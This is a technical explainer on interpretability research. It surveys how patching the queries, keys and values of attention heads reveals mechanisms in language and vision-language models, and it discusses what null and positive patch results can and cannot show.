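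*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes a similar chain in Gemma-2-2B, a text-only model from Google, on the task of predicting what a box contains. Some heads at the box's label in the question attend to the label's earlier occurrence. They pass positional information to heads at the final token through the values of those final-token heads. The final-token heads then inform later heads that attend to the object in the box. The study traced the chain with path patching, which limits a patch to the route between chosen components, rather than by replacing the heads' values directly.

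### Values that carry the letter

Once the location has reached the colon, another 32 heads in layers 19 to 34 read what is in the panel. Gandikota and colleagues call these gaze heads. Patching donor queries into them changed the location being read in 74.0% of cases. Patching in donor image values changed the answer to the letter that the donor has at the recipient's location (E in the example) in 93.7% of cases, whereas the same kind of patch had almost no effect in the binding heads.

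At the gaze heads, by contrast, patching in the donor image's keys left the answer unchanged in 93.2% of cases. If these keys encoded shapes, the patch should have made the heads attend to another panel, as it did at the binding heads. The result is consistent with the keys encoding each panel's location, which was the same in both images. It doesn't show that the gaze heads don't need their keys. Testing whether the keys encode location would require a donor image with the panels in different places.

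| Heads and reading position | Taken from the donor run | Answer in the example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads, shape word | Queries | B (request) | 81.0% |
| 8 heads, shape word | Image keys | D (layout) | 83.1% |
| 10 heads, shape word | Queries and image keys | C (location) | 95.0% |
| 16 binding heads, shape word | Image values | A (unchanged) | 95.4% |
| 16 relay heads, colon | Text keys | A (unchanged) | 99.2% |
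| 16 relay heads, colon | Text values | C (location) | 87.5% |
| 32 gaze heads, colon | Queries | C (location) | 74.0% |
| 32 gaze heads, colon | Image keys | A (unchanged) | 93.2% |
| 32 gaze heads, colon | Image values | E (donor's letter) | 93.7% |

Random heads from the same layers produced almost none of the predicted changes. But a set of heads can be enough to change the answer even when the model has other routes to it. When Gandikota and colleagues prevented the gaze heads from attending to the image, the model still gave the right letter in 88.2% of cases. The tokens between the shape word and the colon had also received information about the letter, which could then pass to the colon. Blocking both routes reduced correct answers to 2.6%.

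The results at the binding and relay heads held when the question named a color or an object instead of a shape. The gaze result mostly did not carry over to a task where each panel contained a three-letter word and the model had to write the whole word. Patching donor image values into the same 32 heads produced the donor's word in only 1.4% of those cases.

Both patches worked more often in the larger model. In the 2-billion-parameter version, donor queries moved the request in 37.5% of cases, and donor image values at the gaze heads produced the donor's letter in 44.5%. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the rates were 82.0% and 97.5%. Gandikota and colleagues also tested five models from other families, but only by patching whole residual vectors and blocking attention, so the evidence that keys and values play different roles comes from Qwen3-VL models alone.

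### Donors that differ in one input

*Represented Is Not Computed* takes a simpler approach, with donors that each differ from the recipient in a single input. Its authors trained three 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from the right and starting at 0. The right answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

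In base 16, for example, both digits of 255 are 15, so the answer is 15 for positions 0 and 1, and 00 for position 2. On combinations of numbers and bases kept out of training, the three models averaged 99.83% accuracy.

Given the formula, a model might first compute $N/B^D$ and then use it to find the digit. Linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a model's activations, explained 96% of the variation in this quotient when applied to the residual stream at the token for $D$. But the positions that produce the answer might still read only $D$ from that token.

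The two possibilities predict different results for the three kinds of donor. For a recipient with $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, whose answer is 15, suitable donors would be:

| What differs | N | B | D | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 16 | 1 | 06 |
| Base | 255 | 10 | 1 | 05 |
| Digit position | 255 | 16 | 2 | 00 |

If the answer positions read the quotient, donors that differ in the number, the base or the digit position should all affect the answer. If they read only the digit position, only donors that differ in digit position should. The study replaced the keys and values from the token for $D$ together in every layer, and let only the answer positions read the replacements. When the digit position differed, 99.84% of answers followed the donor. When the number or the base differed, none did, and the models kept giving the recipient's answer.

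The digit-position donor alone could not show whether the patch transferred the donor's digit position or copied its finished answer. That donor shares the recipient's number and base, so either would produce 00. The other donors rule out copying, because a patch that copied finished answers would have made the output match their answers too.

The patch was also less effective when applied to only one layer. In layer 1, where blocking attention had suggested the strongest dependence, only 67.63% of answers followed the donor on average, ranging from 42.72% to 81.13% across the three models. The answer positions therefore seem to read the digit position in more than one layer.

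The joint patch can't show whether the digit position reaches the answer through the keys or the values. The values could contain it directly. The keys could convey it by changing how much attention the token receives, and so how much is left for the digits of the number and the base. Or the effect could require both. In the results for the number and the base, opposite effects of keys and values could in principle have cancelled, but they are unlikely to have done so in every test case of three separately trained models. Key-only and value-only patches with the same donors could distinguish these possibilities. They still wouldn't show how the answer positions combine the three inputs, and *Represented Is Not Computed* leaves open whether the models compute something like the quotient there.

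## Language-model experiments in which the keys or the values carry the effect

In the panel task, the keys mattered in one set of heads and the values in two others. Four 2026 studies of how models handle ordinary text also differed on whether the keys or the values mattered. In one, restoring a single key repaired a damaged lookup. In two others, most of the effect passed through the values. The fourth found both patterns in the same heads, depending on which part of the prompt differed between the donor and recipient runs.

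### Restoring a single key after damage

If a text contains "Anna Oslo" and ends with a second "Anna", a language model can predict that "Oslo" comes next. Transformers do this with an induction circuit. An earlier layer copies information about the first "Anna" one position forward to "Oslo", where the needed word is stored, so that the key there matches the query from the second "Anna". In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the lookup depends on that one key.

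The experiments mainly used hybrid models, which place a few ordinary attention layers among layers that need less compute. These other layers either attend to a short window of recent tokens or keep a running summary of the text. This makes the experiments easier because one layer prepares the key and a different layer uses it.

Each prompt has the form A B … C D … A, so the correct continuation is B. The score is the logit of B minus the logit of D. Cheng and colleagues first ran the intact prompt and stored its activations; this is the donor run. They then ran the same prompt again while disrupting the information about A that reaches the position of B, and restored one clean activation in the next attention layer. Recovery is the share of the drop in score that the clean activation reverses.

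In Qwen3.5-4B, they damaged layer 18 and made the repair in layer 19. Over 200 paired prompts, the damage lowered the score by 1.44 on average, and restoring the key at B raised it by 1.42, a recovery of 98.3%. Restoring other activations did almost nothing:

| Model | Loss from damage | Clean key at B | Clean value at B | Clean query | Clean key at a wrong position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 | +1.42 | +0.03 | +0.01 | Not reported |
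| 318M hybrid | 2.22 | +1.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| 79M hybrid | 2.71 | +2.68 | +0.06 at most | 0.00 | −1.34 |
| Small two-layer model | 4.42 | +4.42 | +0.12 | 0.00 | −1.10 |

The wrong-position control rules out the explanation that any clean key would help. In two of the models, a clean key in the wrong position made the score worse. Cheng and colleagues don't report this control for Qwen3.5-4B, so the evidence that position matters comes from the smaller models they trained themselves.

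The 83.1% recovery in the 318-million-parameter hybrid needs more caution than the other figures. The damage affected two later attention layers, and Cheng and colleagues restored the key in each layer separately, then added the gains in score, 1.33 and 0.51. Restoring both keys at once might have given a different total, and they call the percentage a descriptive aggregate. A simpler test in the same model used a single attention layer and scored the answer by its negative log-likelihood, which rises as the answer becomes less probable. The damage raised this measure by 0.53, and the clean key removed 0.43 of that, a recovery of 80.5%. The value and the wrong-position key had almost no effect.

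The lookup needs information about both "Anna" and "Oslo" at the position of "Oslo", but the disruption mainly removed the information about "Anna". Patching the values had no effect because they have to supply "Oslo", which comes from the token itself and mostly survived. Patching the queries also had no effect, as expected, because damage at an earlier position is unlikely to reach the final token's query by the next layer.

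### Keys that need a matching query

Keys can contribute to an effect without being sufficient to produce it. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained a four-layer model on prompts that pair adjectives with labels. The model learned to retrieve an adjective's label by matching the adjective to another occurrence of the same word. They then retrained only the embeddings (input vectors) of 16 adjectives so that, for example, "pleasant" would also retrieve the label of "wonderful". Accuracy on such questions rose from 36.1% to 100%.

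To see which activations carried the new skill, they copied activations from the retrained model into the original one:

| Copied into the original model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.1% |
| Values at the attended positions | 36.1% |
| Keys at the attended positions | 50.6% |
| Query | 62.0% |
| Query and keys | 100% |

The key-only patch recovered less than a quarter of the improvement, even though the new skill depended entirely on queries and keys. A retrained key works fully only with a retrained query, because the attention score depends on both. If the experiment had stopped at the key-only patch, the keys would have looked like a minor factor.

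The broader matching also caused errors, because adjectives of the same category now competed with one another. When a prompt gave a similar adjective a different label, the model more often chose the wrong record. Cheng and colleagues replaced the competing adjectives' keys with keys from an unrelated category, and accuracy recovered. Inserting competing keys into prompts that had no conflict produced the errors. Doing the same with the values neither restored accuracy nor produced the errors.

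### Swapping the labels or changing a sentence

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found both patterns in one group of heads. They studied how a model learns a made-up labelling rule from examples. A prompt might contain lines such as "The soup was cold -> bar" and "We had a lovely evening -> foo", followed by a new sentence and an arrow. The model has to work out that "bar" marks complaints and "foo" marks praise.

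According to Gao and Gao, each label token comes to hold both its own identity and the class of the sentence before it. At the final arrow, about 90 heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the classes stored at the labels and copy the labels that match. If this is right, the keys should hold the class and the values the label's identity.

Gao and Gao tested the idea with two kinds of donor prompt. One swaps the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout and leaves the sentences unchanged. The other keeps the labels but replaces one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, so that "foo" now follows a complaint. Both should push the model towards the other label, for different reasons. Gao and Gao measured the push as a change in the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means the model assigns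 the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, swapping the labels lowered the margin by 7.18 nats. Replacing the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer with those from the donor run reproduced this drop exactly. Gao and Gao point out that this match was guaranteed. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, and those tokens can affect other positions only through their keys and values. When all of these come from the donor run, every other position computes what it did in the donor run. This would also be true of an untrained transformer, so the result confirms that the code works but provides no information about the model.

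Gao and Gao reproduced 86% of the swap's effect by replacing only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29. Three of the 72 key-value groups in those layers carried about half of the swap's effect, and one carried a quarter.

For the eight heads that separate the classes most sharply, Gao and Gao also report separate key and value patches under both prompt changes. The table gives the change in the margin, in nats:

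| Donor prompt | Whole donor prompt | Donor keys, eight heads | Donor values, eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels swapped | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence of the opposite class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

With swapped labels, only the values moved the answer in the donor's direction. With a changed sentence, only the keys did.

### Why the two-way result is stronger

When Gao and Gao swapped the labels, patching the values had a large effect and patching the keys had no effect in the expected direction. On its own, this result fits their account, but it could also mean that the code failed to replace the keys, or that the heads attend to the labels in the same way whatever the keys contain. The experiment with the changed sentence makes both alternatives unlikely, because donor keys in the same heads at the same kind of position did shift the answer as predicted.

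Donor values slightly raised the margin after the sentence change. If they simply disrupted these heads, they should have lowered it there as well, so the result also rules out that explanation. Nor can a difference in strength between the two patches explain both rows of the table. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different processes.

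The pattern is less clear for keys than for values. The two key effects are almost the same size, 0.56 and 0.55 nats, but have opposite signs. Swapping the labels therefore changed the keys enough to affect the result, but in a way that favoured the original answer. The keys must contain more than the class of the sentence. Reporting only the size of each effect would have hidden the difference between the two experiments.

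The eight heads also account for a limited part of the total. Their keys carried 19% of the effect of the changed sentence, and their values carried 30% of the effect of the swapped labels. For the sentence change, patching all heads in layers 21 to 29 at the label tokens had a much larger effect, lowering the margin by 2.35 of the 2.87 nats. The paper's main text attributes this reduction to the keys, but its table of effects lists the same number as a patch of keys and values together. If the table is right, the patch shows that the effect passes through the label tokens in these layers but not whether keys or values carry it, and the eight-head result is better evidence on that question.

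Gao and Gao also checked that the effect depended on the class of the sentence. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, and no patch from that donor moved it by more than 0.06. For the other two models they studied, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the table of effects lists joint patches of keys and values. In Llama, the sentence change acted through the label tokens in layers 7 to 20 and hardly at all in earlier or later layers. These results support the same general account, but only the Qwen results separate keys from values. The two rows also come from different sets of prompts, 144 for the label swap and 176 for the sentence change.

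### Joining the two halves of a split word

The clearest report of a pure value effect concerns a much simpler task. Tokenizers often split words into pieces, which the model then has to combine. Busigin and Pinter (2026, *Inside the LLM Word Factory*) studied this in Llama 2-7B by splitting words that are normally a single token, so that "poor" became "po" and "or".

Busigin and Pinter measured the cosine similarity between the residual vector at the last piece of a split word and the vector for the unsplit word, both in layer 30. A similarity near 1 means the model has rebuilt the word. "Po" and "or" reached 0.91, but "err" and "or" reached only 0.48, so the model largely failed to rebuild "error". When similarity was higher, the model's top prediction for the next token also matched its prediction after the whole word more often, 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest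 similarity and 24% for the lowest fifth.

They then built 6,409 pairs like this one, each with a successful word as the donor and a failed word with the same second piece as the recipient. Before patching, the recipient's vector had an average similarity of about 0.43 to the donor's whole word, compared with about 0.95 in the donor run. Replacing the attention output at the last piece in layer 1 (the second layer) closed 53% of this gap, far more than replacing it in any other layer.

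Three heads accounted for most of that. Patching the output of head 27 closed 17% of the gap, patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, and patching all three closed 39%, more than the sum of the separate figures. When Busigin and Pinter patched the parts of the attention computation separately, patching the values at the first piece produced nearly the whole effect. They describe the effects of the queries, keys and attention weights as negligible, but the main text gives no numbers for them.

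A head that always attends to the preceding token would produce this result. It would attend to "po" and "err" equally, so replacing the keys would have little effect, but replacing the values would change the head's output. Busigin and Pinter suggest that models such as Llama, which encode the distance between tokens, can attend to the preceding token in a single step, but they have not tested this explanation.

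The prompts also gave the keys few positions to distinguish. Each consisted of a start token and the two pieces of a word, so the last piece could attend to only three positions, including its own. A normal sentence has more positions, so it isn't clear whether the keys would matter as little to these heads in ordinary text. The values would presumably still have to carry the identity of the first piece.

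### Retrieved text that contradicts an instruction

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, studied a more practical problem in longer prompts. Each prompt contains a set of instructions, called a skill, and a retrieved document that may help with the task. For example, the skill might require vegan cooking while the document is a traditional recipe that includes eggs, so the model should use the recipe but leave out the eggs. Nine models gave valid answers in 25.7% of cases when the document conflicted with the skill, compared with 78.2% when it restated the skill's requirements.

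In four of these models, Jiang and colleagues tested whether the conflicting document changes where the model attends or what information it takes from those positions. The recipient run had the conflicting document, and the donor run had a compatible one. They patched the attention output at one step near the start of the answer, soon after the two runs began to diverge. The score was the log-probability of valid answers minus that of answers that follow the document instead of the skill.

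A patch could use the donor's attention weights, its values or both. The weight patch combines changes in the queries and keys, so this study has no key-only result. The next table shows how much each patch raised the score when it covered the whole prompt. The last column is the interaction term:

| Model | Weights and values | Values only | Weights only | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.367 | 0.934 | 0.207 | 0.226 |
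| Gemma-3-12B | 2.175 | 1.472 | 0.265 | 0.438 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.322 | 0.857 | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.694 | 1.400 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

The values alone produced 64.8% to 82.6% of the joint effect, and the attention weights alone produced 8.5% to 15.1%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the values explain most of the difference between the two runs. That ranking looks reliable, but the percentages for the weights do not, because the interaction between weights and values is larger than the weights' own effect in all four models. The donor's weights raise the score more when they are applied to the donor's values, adding 17% to 35% of the joint effect.

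Limiting the patch to the retrieved document gave a similar ranking. The values produced 52.4% to 84.7% of the joint effect and the weights 17.7% to 26.3%. In Qwen3-14B the two shares add up to 111%, so the separate effects overlap. The joint effect was also much smaller than when the whole prompt was patched (0.460 versus 1.367 in Llama-3-8B). By this stage, positions outside the document already contained information from it, and the model read the conflict from those positions too.

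All these percentages are shares of what attention contributed in the patch, not of the whole difference between the runs. In Gemma-3-12B, replacing the entire residual vector at the same step raised the score by 4.963, more than twice as much as replacing the attention output. However, an intervention on the values changed what the models wrote, raising the share of valid answers by 5.94 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 5.48 in Qwen3-14B. Random interventions had almost no effect.

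The prompts may also have favoured the values over the keys. Jiang and colleagues had the two documents written separately from the same specification, so they differ in more than the conflicting detail, and every difference in wording changes the values. The skill and the task are identical in both prompts, and the document plays the same part in each, so the model probably distributes its attention in much the same way.

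### The prompt change decides what a patch can show

The table below lists the results. The percentages are not comparable across rows because the studies measure different outcomes and divide by different totals.

| Study and model | What differed between the runs | Where the patch was made | Key result | Value result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | Damage to information about the preceding word | Earlier occurrence of the answer, layer 19 | 98.3% of the loss recovered | 0.03 of 1.44 recovered |
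| Gao and Gao, Qwen3-4B-Base | All labels swapped | Label tokens, eight heads | +0.56 nats, against the expected direction | −2.16 nats |
| Gao and Gao, Qwen3-4B-Base | One sentence of the opposite class | Label tokens, eight heads | −0.55 nats | +0.10 nats, against the expected direction |
| Busigin and Pinter, Llama 2-7B | First piece of a split word | First piece, layer 1 | Negligible | Nearly all of attention's effect |
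| Jiang and colleagues, four models | Compatible or conflicting document | Whole prompt | Not tested (weights: 8.5–15.1% of the joint effect) | 64.8–82.6% of the joint effect |

A head needs both keys and values to work, so these experiments don't sort heads into those that work through keys and those that work through values. A patch transfers only the differences between donor and recipient. A key-only patch therefore does nothing if the donor and recipient keys are equal, or if they differ only in ways that don't affect their dot products with the query. It also does nothing if it changes the scores at all positions by the same amount, because the softmax cancels such a change.

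In another experiment, Gao and Gao left all the examples unchanged and replaced only the final sentence, which the model has to label, with one of the opposite class. This lowered the margin by 1.33 nats. The label tokens come before that sentence, so their keys and values are identical in both runs. With these prompts, a key-only or value-only patch at the labels would therefore have exactly zero effect, even though the model needs those keys and values to answer. The difference has to pass through the queries instead. Two heads that encode the class of the final sentence carried 0.53 nats of the drop. When Gao and Gao held the queries of layers 24 to 35 at their original values, only 0.04 nats of that remained.

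Changing the labels produces an effect in the values, changing an example sentence produces one in the keys, and changing the final sentence produces one in the queries. The mechanism is essentially the same in all three cases.

Busigin and Pinter's experiment has a similar reversal. Besides the pairs that share their second piece, they built 6,254 pairs that share the first, such as "fo" and "lder" with "fo" and "od". The values at the first piece are identical within each of these pairs, because nothing at or before that position differs. Replacing the attention output in layer 1 closed only 1% of the gap, compared with 53% for the pairs that share their second piece. The same heads presumably still passed on the identity of the first piece, but the patch had no difference to transfer. The effect moved to the MLP in the same layer, where a patch closed 53% of the gap.

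The patch's effect also depends on what the model has to do with the text. Busigin and Pinter compared split words with ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", which also share their last token but don't need joining. On a measure suited to both cases, the attention patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for phrases.

### Telling an uninformative null from an informative one

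Some null key effects do reflect how the head works. In Gao and Gao's study, certain heads in layers 20 to 23 attend about equally to all the labels and collect a signal that indicates whether any label has appeared twice. The donor prompts replaced repeated labels with new ones. Donor values in these heads carried 93% to 100% of the change in the signal, and donor keys carried 3% to 10%. Because these heads average over all the labels, they depend little on keys that distinguish between them, so a small key effect is expected.

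The null result in the split-word experiment is more informative than it would be if the keys had been equal by design. "Po" and "err" are different tokens, so their keys could well have differed, and the finding is based on thousands of such pairs. The main doubt is whether the heads had enough positions to attend to, since there were only three.

The attention weights can help distinguish these cases. If a key-only patch leaves them unchanged, the head's output can't change either, and the experimenter should check whether the two prompts differ in a way that would shift the head's attention. A new donor prompt that moves the relevant information to another position would be a fairer test. If the weights change but the output doesn't, the values at the competing positions are probably too similar for the shift to matter. The problem is then in the recipient prompt, which needs more varied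 content. If the head's output changes but the model's answer doesn't, the explanation lies in later layers.

The same reasoning applies to a null value effect. Cheng and colleagues found almost no value effect in their repair experiment because their damage left the answer word in place. In a separate value-only test on the models they trained, they replaced the answer words B and D with two new words while holding each head's queries, keys and attention weights fixed. They also tested which answer the head selects by keeping the answer words in place but swapping the words before them, so that A B … C D became C B … A D, and patching the result at the reading position. In all eight combinations of model, training run and attention layer they compared, the head with the largest effect on selecting the answer also had the largest effect on copying it.

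## Tracing where a key or value came from and which feature in it matters

If a key-only patch changes the answer, something in the key matters, but the patch doesn't show which part, because a key is a projection of everything in the residual stream at its position. The part that matters could come from the token itself or from any earlier head or MLP. To narrow it down, researchers can patch only what one earlier component contributed to the key, or split the attention score into contributions from features, which are directions in a model's activations that ideally stand for something a person can name.

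### The induction circuit and three kinds of composition

The textbook case is the induction circuit from the "Anna Oslo" example. Let $e$ be the part of the residual stream at "Oslo" that comes from the token itself, and let $o$ be the information about "Anna" that a head in an earlier layer wrote there. Leaving aside normalisation and the rest of the stream, a later head's key and value at "Oslo" are

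$$k = W_K e + W_K o, \qquad v = W_V e + W_V o$$

The query at the second "Anna" matches $W_K o$, while the word to copy comes from $W_V e$. Cheng and colleagues could repair a damaged lookup by restoring the key alone because the useful parts of the key and value have different origins, even though both belong to the same position.

Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in a two-layer model without MLPs. It also worked on random tokens repeated in the same order, where the model can't rely on which words usually follow each other. They distinguish three ways in which an earlier head can affect a later one:

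- In query composition, the earlier head writes at the reading position and changes the later head's query.
- In key composition, it writes at an attended position and changes the later head's key there.
- In value composition, it also writes at an attended position but changes the value.

The induction circuit uses key composition. Two heads linked by value composition act like a single extra head whose attention weights are the matrix product of theirs. For example, if each head attends to the preceding token, the pair moves information forward by two tokens.

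The model's parameters give a rough measure of how strongly two heads are connected. For key composition, Elhage and colleagues use

$$\frac{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K \, W_O W_V \rVert}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K \rVert \; \lVert W_O W_V \rVert}$$

where $W_Q^\top W_K$ belongs to the later head, $W_O W_V$ belongs to the earlier one, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They subtract the value expected for random matrices. In their two-layer model, only key composition stood out, and only with one first-layer head. (They later reported that a software bug had introduced an error into the diagram of these scores.) In any case, the parameters show only which heads can communicate. On a given prompt, the earlier head may write nothing that the later one uses, and finding out takes an intervention.

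### Path patching, step by step

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to trace such connections in GPT-2 small, which was already orders of magnitude smaller than the best models of the day. They used the Mary-and-John task, with donor prompts that replaced the names with three unrelated ones. To test whether a sender head affects a receiver head through its key, an experimenter runs the model four times:

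1. Run the donor prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run the recipient prompt and store the output of every head.
3. Run the recipient prompt again with the sender's output replaced by the donor's. Hold every other head's output at its value from the second run, but let the MLPs recompute. Record the key that the receiver would compute from this altered residual stream.
4. Run the recipient prompt once more and insert only the recorded key. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

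The same procedure works for a query or a value. If $o_s$ and $o'_s$ are the sender's outputs in the recipient and donor runs, and if we ignore normalisation and any MLPs in between, the key inserted at position $j$ is

$$k_j + W_K (o'_s - o_s)$$

This is a key-only patch in which a single component supplies the change. An ordinary one includes the differences from all components, along with any difference in the token itself.

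Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the name-copying heads at the last token attend mostly to "Mary". The search then reached the following heads, each labelled by its layer and its number within the layer:

| Sender heads | Where they write | Receiver heads | Input affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 (S-Inhibition) | Last token | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (name-copying) | Query |
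| 0.1, 3.0 (duplicate-token) and 5.5, 6.9 (induction) | Second "John" | S-Inhibition | Value |
| 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | Second "John" | S-Inhibition | Key |
| 2.2, 4.11 (previous-token) | Token after the first "John" | Induction | Key |

The previous-token heads mark the word after the first "John". At the second "John", the induction heads detect that mark through their keys and write a signal that the name has appeared before. The S-Inhibition heads ("S" for the repeated subject) carry this signal to the last token through their values. There the signal enters the queries of the name-copying heads, so they attend less to "John" and copy "Mary". Wang and colleagues found no significant effect through the queries of the S-Inhibition or induction heads.

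Separating the key and value routes also showed that the duplicate-token heads support the right answer through the S-Inhibition heads' values but work against it through those heads' keys. Patching a duplicate-token head's output would show only the net effect.

Path patching shows which heads information passes between, but not what that information is. To identify it, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-Inhibition heads' outputs with those from donor prompts that reversed the position of the repeated name, which name was repeated, or both. The average logit difference was 3.55 without a patch. It fell to 1.77 when only the name was reversed, to −0.99 when only the position was reversed, and to −3.16 when both were. The heads' outputs therefore carry both the name and its position, and the position has the larger effect.

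Changing the position information in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads reproduced at least 88% of the drop that patching the S-Inhibition heads caused. The S-Inhibition heads' values thus carry a position that later queries use to direct attention, much as the relay heads' values do in the panel task.

### Direct paths and total effects

Replacing a sender's output and letting the whole model recompute measures the sender's total effect. Path patching measures its effect along a direct path, which Wang and colleagues allow to pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads. For example, the previous-token heads write at the word after the first "John", and only attention heads can move information from there to the last token. With every other head frozen, the previous-token heads therefore have exactly zero direct effect on the logits, although they influence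 the answer through the induction heads.

A direct effect can also exceed the total effect. Suppose a sender directly adds 1 to an attention score, while a head in between reads the sender's output and subtracts 0.8 from the same score. The direct effect is 1 and the total effect is 0.2. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this kind of cancellation in heads that seem to erase what earlier layers wrote.

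Freezing excludes the reactions of other heads in the third run, so the recorded key contains only the sender's own contribution. In the fourth run, however, heads after the receiver can still compensate. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name-copying heads with average values, the backup heads limited the fall in the logit difference to 5%.

When a sender changes both the key and the value at a position, testing one route at a time leaves out the interaction term. Testing one sender at a time can miss heads that write the same information into a key.

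Wang and colleagues' own checks suggest that their circuit is incomplete. It kept 87% of the model's logit difference when they replaced every other head's output with an average. But a search found sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model left the two up to 3.09 logits apart.

### Query and value routes in a newer circuit

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used path patching on larger models, with a task in which facts change. A prompt states that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, then instructs the model to swap the items in boxes S and R. When asked what Box R contains, the model should answer "sock". It could update its records as soon as it processes the instruction, or keep the original records and select which one to use when it processes the question.

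To identify the heads involved, Oh and Demberg compared 100 prompts with donors in which the boxes held different objects. They replaced either the part of a receiver's query that came from a sender or the part of its value. Working back from the answer in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, they found a chain that alternates between the two:

1. Heads that carry information about the swap affect the queries of heads that update the position to look for.
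2. The updating heads' output reaches "dereferencing" heads at the final colon through their values.
3. The dereferencing heads' output enters the queries of answer heads, which attend to "sock" in its original sentence.

The final circuit contained 38 of the model's 672 heads. When all the other heads' outputs were replaced with average outputs, the model still ranked the right object highest among the candidates 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Information about "sock" went from its original mention to the answer without passing through an updated record of Box R, which suggests that the model computes the box's contents only after the question appears. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reached a similar conclusion.

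The path patches covered queries and values but not keys. Oh and Demberg then copied the attention weights of the dereferencing heads from prompts that listed the boxes in a different order. This raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79, so the heads help select which record to read. However, patching the weights can't separate the query's contribution from that of the keys.

They therefore edited one feature in the queries and keys. They assumed that each box and its object share an ID, and estimated the vector difference between two IDs by averaging queries or keys over many prompts. Adding this difference to a query should make the head attend to another box, and swapping the IDs in the keys should have the same effect. Changing both the query and the keys it originally matched to the new ID should restore the match and remove the effect.

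| What changed in Gemma-2-9B | Shift in attention (log ratio) | Shift in answer (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 |
| Keys at box and object names | 2.08 | 3.51 |
| Keys at box names only | 1.92 | 0.04 |
| Keys at object names only | 2.25 | 4.35 |
| Query and keys together | −0.12 | 1.57 |
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 |

The attention results fit the prediction well. The shift of 2.66 corresponds to a roughly fourteenfold rise in the odds of attending to the other box's tokens, and the combined edit removed this effect, though it still moved the answer by 1.57 logits, more than a random direction did. Redirecting attention does not always change the answer, since the edit to the box names shifted attention almost as strongly as the other edits but left the answer unchanged. The object names hold the word that the model needs to copy.

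The same test gave much weaker shifts in Gemma-3-12B and a different pattern in two Llama models. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the query moved attention by 0.18, about the same as a random direction, while shifting the keys moved it by 1.20. The combined edit didn't cancel the effect. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama models rely more on binding information in the keys. But a change in the keys can redirect attention only if it changes their dot products with the query, so the queries presumably contain matching information that averaging failed to isolate. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their method can miss information that isn't stored along a simple direction. These results also come from a single preprint, whose circuit was identified from prompts with one swap and single-token objects.

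### Anthropic's query-key attributions

Path patching and averaging both depend on the experimenter's choice of prompts. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, look for the relevant features without a donor prompt. The Anthropic researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each residual vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, plus an error. They label each feature by looking at texts in which it is active. If $f_a$ are the features at the reading position and $g_b$ those at an attended position, the attention score before scaling is

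$$s = \sum_a \sum_b f_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_b + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and together the terms equal the score.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads about a visit to Aunt Sally and later predicts "Sally" to continue a sentence that breaks off after "Aunt". The query-key attributions show that the heads responsible attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads mark "Sally" as an aunt's name by copying information from "Aunt" to the "Sally" token, as in the induction circuit. Much of these earlier heads' attention score comes from a match between first names and titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", so they do more than attend to the preceding token.

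Patching a whole key can't separate matches that contribute to the same attention score. Suppose the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops after "Aunt Mary". One match links "Mary" to the token that follows "Mary", and another links two features for names of aunts and uncles. Patching in a donor key would replace both matches at once.

The same approach applies to values. With the attention weights held fixed, a feature $g$ at position $j$ contributes to a later feature $t$ at position $i$ through one head by the amount

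$$A_{ij}\; t^\top W_O W_V\, g$$

Kamath and colleagues use this quantity to find which heads carry a given feature, then examine the scores of those heads.

These sums describe how the model arrives at a score, but they don't show that its answer depends on any particular term. Kamath and colleagues tested this with a key-only intervention. They reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where the chosen heads compute their keys, and left the heads' values unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead.

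The test required editing roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention weights of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect. They suspect that later heads compensate for the edits when their attention weights aren't frozen, which would be another case where direct and total effects differ.

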